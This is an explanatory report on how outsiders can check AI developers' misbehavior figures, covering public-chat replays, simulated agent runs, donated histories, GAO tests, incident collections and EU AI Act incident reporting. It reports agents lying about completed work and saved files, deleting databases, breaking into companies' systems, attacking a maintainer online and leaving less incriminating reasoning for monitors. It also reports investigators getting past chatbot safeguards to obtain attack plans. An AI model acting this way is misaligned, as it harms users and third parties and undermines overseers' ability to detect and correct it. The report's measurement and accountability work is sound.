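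The miss affects how much weight to give later forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model. The repairs make this result more credible than the 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but a simulation has already once wrongly suggested that this behavior had nearly disappeared. In the same document, OpenAI replays GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and finds several differences across the misconduct categories that are too large to be chance.

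This problem would be harder for an outsider. The developer can try to reproduce its own tools, standing instructions and software, but an outsider has to guess at much of this or rely on whatever the API provides.

### Replacing private traffic with WildChat

WildChat gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish anonymized transcripts. An outsider can download the conversations, take a random sample, delete the last reply in each, and have a current model write a new one. Grading the new replies gives an estimated misbehavior rate.

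There were good reasons to doubt that public conversations could be used to estimate the rate. Sheahan and Carroll note that people who agree to publication may avoid sensitive subjects and that chatbot use has changed since 2024. The conversations are also short. About 67% of those they sampled had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Williams and colleagues ran the test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using 100,000 WildChat conversations for each. The estimates differed from the production rates by an average factor of 2.44. With OpenAI's recent private data, the average factor was 1.75. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, an estimate off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 24 or about 4 per 100,000.

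The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. They were right 63.9% of the time, only somewhat better than guessing. Some of the errors probably involve models with nearly equal rates. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for instance, produced violent content in 11.3 and 11.4 of every 100,000 replies, a difference too small for a sample of this size to detect.

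Most outsiders cannot see a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI's grader normally reads when it looks for misconduct. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misconduct categories from 2.5× to 3.1×. This increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the test covered too few categories and models to rule out a real effect.

In a companion blog post, Sheahan and Carroll analyzed a larger set of models, which included o3 and GPT-5. Their figures come from a different comparison and should be kept apart from those in the paper:

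| WildChat test | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Average error for misconduct, chain of thought visible | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| Average error for misconduct, chain of thought hidden | 3.1× | 4.0× |
| Agreement on which models misbehave more | 63.9% of pairs correct | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

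A rank correlation of 1 would mean that WildChat put the models in the same order as the production data, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. The averages for hidden reasoning mask large differences between categories. Without the chain of thought, the error for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as a fact, roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident reply looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

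Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. This gives outsiders a rough test for implausible claims. Suppose a developer reports 5 cases per 100,000 replies and an outsider finds 80 per 100,000 using WildChat. That is 16 times the reported rate, a larger gap than nearly all of those in OpenAI's test, so the outsider has good reason to ask for an explanation. But if the developer had reported half its true rate, the outsider would probably not notice, because a factor of two is smaller than the method's average error.

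The same limit applies to claims of improvement. By OpenAI's figures, deception fell by a factor of about 2.3 from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. An outsider could run both models on the same WildChat prompts to check whether the newer one deceived less often on them, and some errors would cancel out because they affect both models equally. Confirming how much deception fell in production would be much harder.

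Neither version can measure very rare behavior. OpenAI says its own simulations cannot be expected to measure anything less common than 1 in 200,000 messages. The lowest nonzero rate that a WildChat sample of 100,000 can show is 1 in 100,000.

### Why agent-related categories do worse

Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their eight misconduct categories as most relevant to agents:

- misrepresenting completed work
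- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They report that "raw multiplicative errors" in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest.

The post does not define the term it uses for the 37× figure, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. By the paper's definition, an error is always at least 1×. If the six categories had average errors 37 times larger than the others, the average across all eight misconduct categories would be at least 28×, but the post reports 3.6×. The 37× figure must therefore come from a different calculation, possibly one in which a category with almost no cases produces a very large ratio. The paper avoids such ratios by adding half a case to each count.

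The direction of the finding is better supported than its size. The six categories were again significantly worse on a second measure, which accounts for chance when cases are rare. There were exceptions. For example, WildChat elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its rate in production.

The comparison also provides little evidence about agents that work on their own for long periods, because its production rates came from ChatGPT, where such tasks are far less common than in Codex. For example, it provides no evidence that WildChat helps estimate how often a coding agent deletes files without permission.

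Replaying agent runs is difficult even with private data. A run can include hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on the state of files and outside services at that moment. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the very damage that the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 runs from OpenAI employees' work with Codex. They gave the imitator several aids:

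- the record of the original run
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no aids and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator had all of them.

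Some evidence suggests that these simulations predict real behavior. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The company then saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use.

To repeat this, an outsider would need the transcripts, the code and something that behaves like the original tools, so that they could replay the runs. A useful public dataset of agent runs would therefore have to include much more than WildChat does. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets of long, tool-using sessions and urge developers to check them against private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

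Agent runs are hard to grade even with access to real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the model's chain of thought, but the card also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehavior that the grader no longer recognizes. Astra also misbehaved less in other tests in the card, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but an outsider cannot tell how much of it this explains.

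### What outsiders would need to confirm

Williams and colleagues present the WildChat result as a way for outside researchers to evaluate models without private logs. Anyone can use the method, but outsiders cannot fully check its accuracy without OpenAI's data. The average error of 2.44× comes from comparing public estimates with production rates that only OpenAI can measure. No outside group appears to have replicated the comparison.

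The test also doesn't show how close either rate is to the true one, because OpenAI used the same GPT-5 grader on the WildChat and production replies. If that grader missed half of all deception in both places, the two rates would still agree, but both would be half the true rate. The 2.44× describes only how well WildChat predicts what OpenAI's grader would flag in production.

An outsider also couldn't reproduce all the conditions of the test. Outsiders would have to write their own grader instructions because they have only OpenAI's one-line descriptions of the categories. Sheahan and Carroll passed both sets of conversations through the same safety systems, but a model accessed through the API may have different ones. Each difference could add to the error, and nobody has measured by how much.

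Evaluation awareness may also be a bigger problem with public conversations. GPT-5.2 could hardly tell simulated from real use, but that finding is based on OpenAI's recent traffic. A current model might recognize a WildChat conversation as old, or might have seen it in training, since the dataset has been public for years.

The results may not carry over to other developers, either. Every model in the calibration came from OpenAI, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the data may therefore be especially predictive for OpenAI, and they encourage other developers to run the same comparison. If Anthropic or Google published how far its own WildChat estimates were off, outsiders would at least know whether an error of a factor of two or three is typical.

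Outsiders can already repeat the part of OpenAI's work that uses public conversations. They could run the same models on WildChat, publish their full grader instructions and every graded reply, and compare their rates with OpenAI's WildChat rates. If the rates differed greatly, that would show that the result depends on OpenAI's grader or setup. If they agreed, the WildChat estimates would be more trustworthy, but this would not confirm the production rates.

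### Comparing models from different developers

Anyone can give the same prompts from public conversations to every developer's model, which is a clear advantage over private logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag replies containing anything it considered misaligned, rather than use OpenAI's categories, because the developers have different rules about acceptable content. They then ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged.

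Sheahan and Carroll compared the ranking with published results from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both sets, although the researchers had to infer some of the models' names from release dates. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

Such close agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of brief, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that results on WildChat may reflect a general tendency toward safe behavior that also matters in more serious situations. Their more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, drive both rankings. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct. Newer models also scored better on both measures, which could explain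 part of the agreement even if the two tests had little else in common.

Sheahan and Carroll concede that an OpenAI model used as a grader may favor other OpenAI models because the models follow similar policies. When they used o3 as the grader instead, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does not rule out a shared bias. Outsiders could test for one by repeating the comparison with graders from other developers.

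Even an unbiased ranking would only show how the models compare on the same set of old prompts. It would not verify any developer's reported misbehavior rate, which also depends on who the developer's users are and what they ask for.

### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

When a developer publishes a forecast of a model's misbehavior rate before release, later measurements can show that it was wrong. The developer also can't choose the category or baseline after seeing which looks best. Readers can use its past forecasts to judge how much to trust the next one. Without the registered forecast for GPT-5.4, outsiders would not know that OpenAI's simulation had misestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

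Even a successful forecast leaves much unchecked, because the developer usually produces both the forecast and the measured outcome, using the same grader and the same exclusions. If both exclude business customers, the forecast can be accurate for everyone else while the rate in business customers' conversations goes untested. Outsiders also have to trust the developer to report the outcome, and to report it honestly.

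OpenAI's later forecasts show how easily a prediction can become untestable. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 per 100,000 of the model's replies would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. The estimate did not account for the other safety systems around the model, so OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower.

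Two months later, in the document for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened, because it had changed its simulation too much in the meantime. It promised to make such comparisons a priority. In the same document, OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% below its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5. Most of that apparent drop probably reflects the change in method, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the new method.

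The direct comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced predictions that OpenAI could check later, including a 40% rise in prohibited sexual content and a drop of about 30% in misrepresented work. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (0.1) and did not adjust it for testing many categories at once. OpenAI named four apparent changes, but with 20 categories, chance alone could produce about two.

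A developer can improve its method and still keep its old forecasts testable. It could keep the earlier grader and simulation long enough to score the forecast it made with them. It could also publish the outcome under both the old and new methods, so readers could see how much of any change came from the model rather than the method.

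## Evidence from users, independent tests and affected third parties

Replaying public conversations cannot confirm a production rate that only the developer has measured, but other people have evidence about real use. Users have copies of their own conversations, anyone with an account can test a public product, and an organization that an agent breaks into has its own server logs. Strauss and colleagues found in 2025 that outsiders had little more than piecemeal incident databases, old or overly aggregated chat data, and public testing.

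### Donated chat histories

In a data donation study, users give researchers a copy of their past conversations with a chatbot. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people are entitled to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them (Article 15). They are also entitled to receive the data they provided in a structured, machine-readable format and to pass it on to someone else (Article 20). A user's prompts clearly count as data the user provided, but a chatbot's replies arguably do not, so Article 15 is the firmer basis for requesting whole conversations. This distinction often doesn't matter in practice, because ChatGPT and Claude both let users export a file with both sides of each conversation.

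Researchers can recruit donors through paid survey panels, advertisements or support groups for people who feel that a chatbot harmed them. Each donor requests an export of their conversations and opens it in a program that runs on their own computer. The program removes names and other identifying details, and the donor can delete conversations before uploading the rest. Unlike the users who agreed in advance to let WildChat publish their transcripts, donors usually had these conversations before they thought of sharing them. The researchers can also interview donors and ask them to check a model's claims, for example by looking for a folder backup that the model claimed to have made.

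A donated sample can be less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 500 people donate 1,000 replies each, and the researchers find 175 cases of some misbehavior, or 35 per 100,000 replies. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval would be about 30 to 40 per 100,000. But each person tends to make similar requests, so cases cluster by donor. Statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per donor and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same donor. Even if ρ is 0.01, the design effect is about 11. The 500,000 replies carry about as much information as 45,000 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 18 to 52 per 100,000. Recruiting more donors would narrow it far more than collecting more replies from each.

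Selection bias is harder to fix. Suppose a chatbot has encouraged a delusion in 1% of users, and these users are ten times as likely as everyone else to donate their conversations. They would make up about 9% of the donors. Weighting the sample by age and country would not correct this, because the harm itself makes people more likely to take part. The sample can also understate the harm if donors delete their most embarrassing conversations.

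Donated histories are better suited to testing a claimed improvement, because some of the bias cancels out when the same donors used both models. If 200 donors each had 100 replies from o3 and 100 from gpt-5-thinking, researchers could probably detect a drop in deception as large as the one OpenAI reported. But they would have to grade the replies without the chain of thought, and the donors may have given the two models different tasks.

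### Testing the public products

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, tested whether four chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO used survey and web traffic data to select ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that investigators ran one test per chatbot without the developers' knowledge. The developers therefore could not give the investigators special treatment, as they could in an evaluation they arranged themselves.

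All four chatbots at first refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, they judged the resulting plans largely viable. The plans contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

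The chatbots' contribution is disputed. The investigators assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report does not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its investigation.

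The report, published on November 18, shows that a determined person could get past these products' safeguards, but not how often people succeed. The GAO said that its exercise was not statistically representative, and it agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing chatbots. One success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Even a precise success rate for trained investigators would not show how often real users seek such help or receive it.

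In response, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GAO did not independently verify this. Even if OpenAI is right, a replay with fixed requests cannot show that Astra would have withstood the same investigators, who could have rephrased a refused request or tried another approach.

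The GAO could check OpenAI's claim by rerunning the requests on Astra from an ordinary account and having independent experts grade the replies. It could then give new investigators 12 hours to get past Astra's safeguards. Most outsiders cannot repeat even the first step, because the GAO withheld its prompts to stop others from copying its methods. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* notes that Anthropic also asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results.

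The tests also showed that donated chat histories may be incomplete. Two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' conversations, and the GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. If companies do the same to ordinary users' conversations, the exported histories could lack some of the worst replies.

A broader test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, shows how much results depend on the tester. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. Eight were willing to help, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude was also among the four chatbots that eventually gave the GAO usable information. The results are compatible, because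 a chatbot that resists most requests can still help an investigator who spends hours trying to get around its safeguards.

Public testing works best for checking a claim about a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a developer publishes its prompts and reports that its product answers no more than 1% of them unsafely. If an outsider runs 300 randomly chosen prompts and gets 12 unsafe replies, the claim is probably wrong for the version tested, because a true rate of 1% would produce 12 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The outsider has to record the date and model version, since developers update their products often. For example, OpenAI had moved to a newer version of ChatGPT than the one the GAO tested by the time the GAO published its report.

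### Incidents that users post in public

People who catch an AI system misbehaving sometimes post the transcript. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected such posts from X, formerly Twitter, between October 2025 and March 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behavior such as ignoring a direct instruction. They narrowed the posts down in stages:

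| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching search terms for AI problems, with an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast, cheap model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behavior | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Users discovered some incidents because they knew something that the transcript alone might not show. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved files to disk when it had not, and the user lost the data. The collection also includes cases in which agents deleted a company's production database and a user's entire drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that misunderstood instructions may explain many of the more harmful cases better than scheming does.

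The total of 698 is sensitive to grading errors. The researchers tested their grader on 52 posts, where it agreed with the consensus of two experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. It then sorted 183,420 posts. If it wrongly gave a qualifying score to just one irrelevant post in 400, which a test on 52 posts cannot rule out, those errors would account for about half of the 895. About three-quarters of the incidents also received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehavior or some doubt about credibility. Unlike links to shared chats, screenshots are not hard to fake.

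If most of the incidents are genuine, the total is a lower bound on how many occurred. Many users never notice the misbehavior, do not post about it or cannot share a transcript because of their employer's confidentiality rules. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers. A model that gives bad medical advice to people who trust it would appear far less often in such a collection than a coding agent that deletes files.

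Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 during the study, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so more discussion of scheming cannot easily explain the whole increase. But several developers released new agents in those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use of agents or changes in what people post could also have caused the increase. If people ran five times as many agents, the number of incidents per run would not have risen.

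The observatory recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, above its previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Between the two peaks, the count fell in June to little more than half its July level. The models may have behaved better for a while, or users may have posted less.

If a developer publishes the number of agent runs, outsiders can turn a count of verified incidents into a minimum misbehavior rate, but this minimum will rarely contradict the developer's figure. For example, if outsiders verify 100 incidents involving a model that completed 100 million runs, the rate is at least 0.1 per 100,000 runs. A reported rate of 5 per 100,000 would imply 5,000 incidents, which is consistent with outsiders finding 100. The 100 incidents would contradict the developer if it had claimed that there were only 20.

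### Affected third parties and incident databases

Some incidents affect people who never used the model. The highest-scoring case in *Scheming in the wild* began when an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh documented the incident himself, and data donation would probably have missed his account because he was not the agent's user. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behavior.

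Organizations can also find evidence in their own systems. Hugging Face could do this after OpenAI's agents compromised it between July 11 and 13, 2026, several days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity. An organization can use its server logs to establish what an intruder did and when, without relying on the developer's records. However, it may not be able to tell from the logs that the intruder was an AI model, or which one. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records while Anthropic was testing the model. The business could have noticed the missing records, but it would probably have needed Anthropic's help to trace the deletion to the model.

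Public databases collect such cases, but a single entry can cover hundreds of them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs an incident monitor. One of its entries, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers the nearly 700 cases from *Scheming in the wild*, and another, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers more than 300 incidents from July. Databases built from news reports also favor dramatic stories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the public AI Incident Database.

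Some outside lists of incidents depend on the developers they might help to check. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from their logs. This is only limited reassurance, because an agent that succeeded would be less likely to appear on the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that developers missed or did not report.

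### Estimating how many incidents both lists missed

If a developer and an outside group independently list incidents from the same period, the overlap gives a way to estimate the total. Suppose the developer lists 80 incidents, the outside group lists 30, and 12 appear on both. The developer therefore found 12 of the outside group's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all incidents, its 80 imply a total of 200. In general,

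N = n₁ · n₂ / m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of incidents on both. The lists contain 98 different incidents between them, so about 102 would be missing from both. With only 12 matches, chance alone leaves a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 260 for the total.

The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Real incidents probably violate this, because a deleted database is easier for everyone to notice than a quiet lie about a test result. The same three numbers could then come from a much larger total:

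| Invented example | All incidents | Developer's list | Outside list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 60 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Hard to notice | 300 | 40 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 360 | 80 | 30 | 12 |

Within each row, the lists are independent and the formula gives the correct totals, 40 × 15 / 10 = 60 and 40 × 15 / 2 = 300. Applied to the combined lists, it still gives 200, although the true total is 360. Outsiders could fix this error by estimating each kind of incident separately, if they could tell the two kinds apart. But the larger estimate would then depend on only two matches, and it would double to 600 if there were only one. The estimates would still leave out incidents that could never appear on either list.

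If the outside group copies incidents from the developer's own disclosures, the developer will look more thorough than it is. If all 30 of the group's incidents were copied, all 30 would match and the formula would give a total of 80, as though the developer had missed nothing. Comparing METR's catalogue with the disclosures it draws on would have this problem.

Errors can also inflate the estimate. If the developer removes so many details that outsiders recognize only 6 of the 12 matches, the estimate doubles to 400. The estimate will also be too high if the two lists cover different kinds of use and therefore overlap less than they would by chance. The developer and the outsiders need the same definition of an incident, the same dates and enough detail to match cases.

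If the developer does not disclose how many runs the estimate covers, the 18 incidents that only the outside group found may be the most useful evidence. Outsiders can ask the developer about each one, and the answer would show whether the developer missed the incident, classified it differently or left it out of its published list.

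## Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

A developer can refuse to answer an outside group that asks about incidents missing from its list, but it has less freedom to refuse the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces the AI Act against the makers of large AI models. The Act requires these companies to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand evidence and impose fines.

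The Act contains two reporting duties, one for AI systems with high-risk uses and one for the most capable general-purpose models. Both rely on the definition in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*. A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
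- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results rather than by the model's behavior, so a model could deceive a million people without causing a serious incident if no serious harm followed.

### High-risk systems

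An AI system is high-risk if it is intended for certain uses in sensitive areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, or if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the classification generally depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, contracts and marketing. A chatbot sold for general use is therefore unlikely to be high-risk unless its stated purposes include one of these uses.

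The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 73* requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to report serious incidents. The provider normally reports to the regulator of the country where the incident occurred, but in some cases it reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a business using the system must report the incident itself if it cannot reach the provider, for example because the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

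The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) presents the reporting duty partly as an early-warning system for harmful patterns. However, the duty is unlikely to produce reports for some time, because an amendment known as the Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028, for regulated products.

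### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 is currently the most relevant provision for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could affect the EU as a whole. The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, with special rules for models released earlier, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

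Specific deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025. Its deadlines for a first report mostly match those for high-risk systems:

| Outcome | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
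| Widespread infringement of people's rights across several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement, so a developer that detects an incident late can report it late without missing the deadline. If an agent breaks into a company on March 1 and the developer learns on March 20 that its model was involved, the first report is due by March 25.

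The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response. It must also describe the available material on the model's involvement, which helps the AI Office decide what evidence to request. While a case is unresolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and describes any related patterns, such as data on near misses. Developers must keep this documentation for at least five years, so it may outlast the ordinary logs from the same period.

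The Code also requires developers to review media reports, social media posts and incident databases. This should make their own incident lists more complete, but those lists would no longer be independent of the ones outsiders compile, so the overlap between them would be less useful for estimating how many incidents were missed.

### Three cases

If a chatbot falsely claims to have finished a task, the developer does not have to report it, because the lie alone causes none of the harms in the definition. The reporting duty might cover none of the 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's replies that OpenAI's monitor flagged. The developer would have to report a false claim that led to serious harm. For example, if an engineer relied on a false claim that a safety check was complete, and a power station suffered serious and irreversible disruption as a result, the developer would have two days to report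 it.

Lost work is harder to classify because the Act's definitions do not make clear whether data counts as property or how much loss makes the harm serious. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 falsely confirmed that it had saved files, and the user lost the data.

A developer and the Commission could disagree about whether an agent that enters another company's server without permission has caused a serious incident. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, but the Act's definition of a serious incident, which prevails if the two conflict, does not mention cyberattacks. The developer could therefore argue that a break-in that damaged nothing does not qualify. If the agent read personal data, the Commission could reply that this infringed fundamental rights.

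Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The agents were being tested at the time, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks from a model's development, and the Code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The exclusion is also a weaker defense when the developer has already released the model it is testing.

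The hardest case is a death that follows a conversation with a chatbot, because the developer has to judge whether the conversation caused it. If the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model's involvement led to the death, even indirectly, it has ten days to report. Timing alone is weak evidence of causation. Among 100 million users, an annual suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 would mean about 10,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of those people would have used it in their last days.

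The transcript is better evidence, because the developer has much stronger grounds to suspect a link if the model encouraged the person to die than if it urged them to call a crisis line. But nobody can know for certain what the person would have done without the conversation. The developer may also never learn of the death, since it sees only that the user has stopped writing. If the developer files no report, an outsider cannot tell whether it was unaware of the death, considered a link unlikely or broke the rules.

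### How the Commission can test a report

An incident report is the developer's own account, but the Commission can check it. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and any further information needed to demonstrate compliance, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

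To check a developer's reported count of how often a model broke out of a test environment last summer, the Commission would need records from that period, because an evaluation could only show whether the model is still capable of doing so. The most useful records would include the developer's searches of its agent logs and the cases it examined but decided not to report.

The Commission can also receive complaints from companies that build products on a general-purpose model and believe the model's developer has failed to report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. Investigating these complaints takes staff. Before the enforcement powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

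So far, the Commission has publicly confirmed using only information requests, the first of which it sent in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on August 26, but Mondaq dates them to August 29. One set, sent to developers, covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright.

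In early November, three months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission could not work out the total number of incidents from the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed. It asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and which ones had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Commission still had no overall view and that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

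The Commission received both companies' replies on November 24, KultureGeek reports. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### What outsiders can see

Developers send their incident reports to the authorities, and the Code does not require them to publish any. It does require them to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to platform data, but they have no comparable right to see incident reports.

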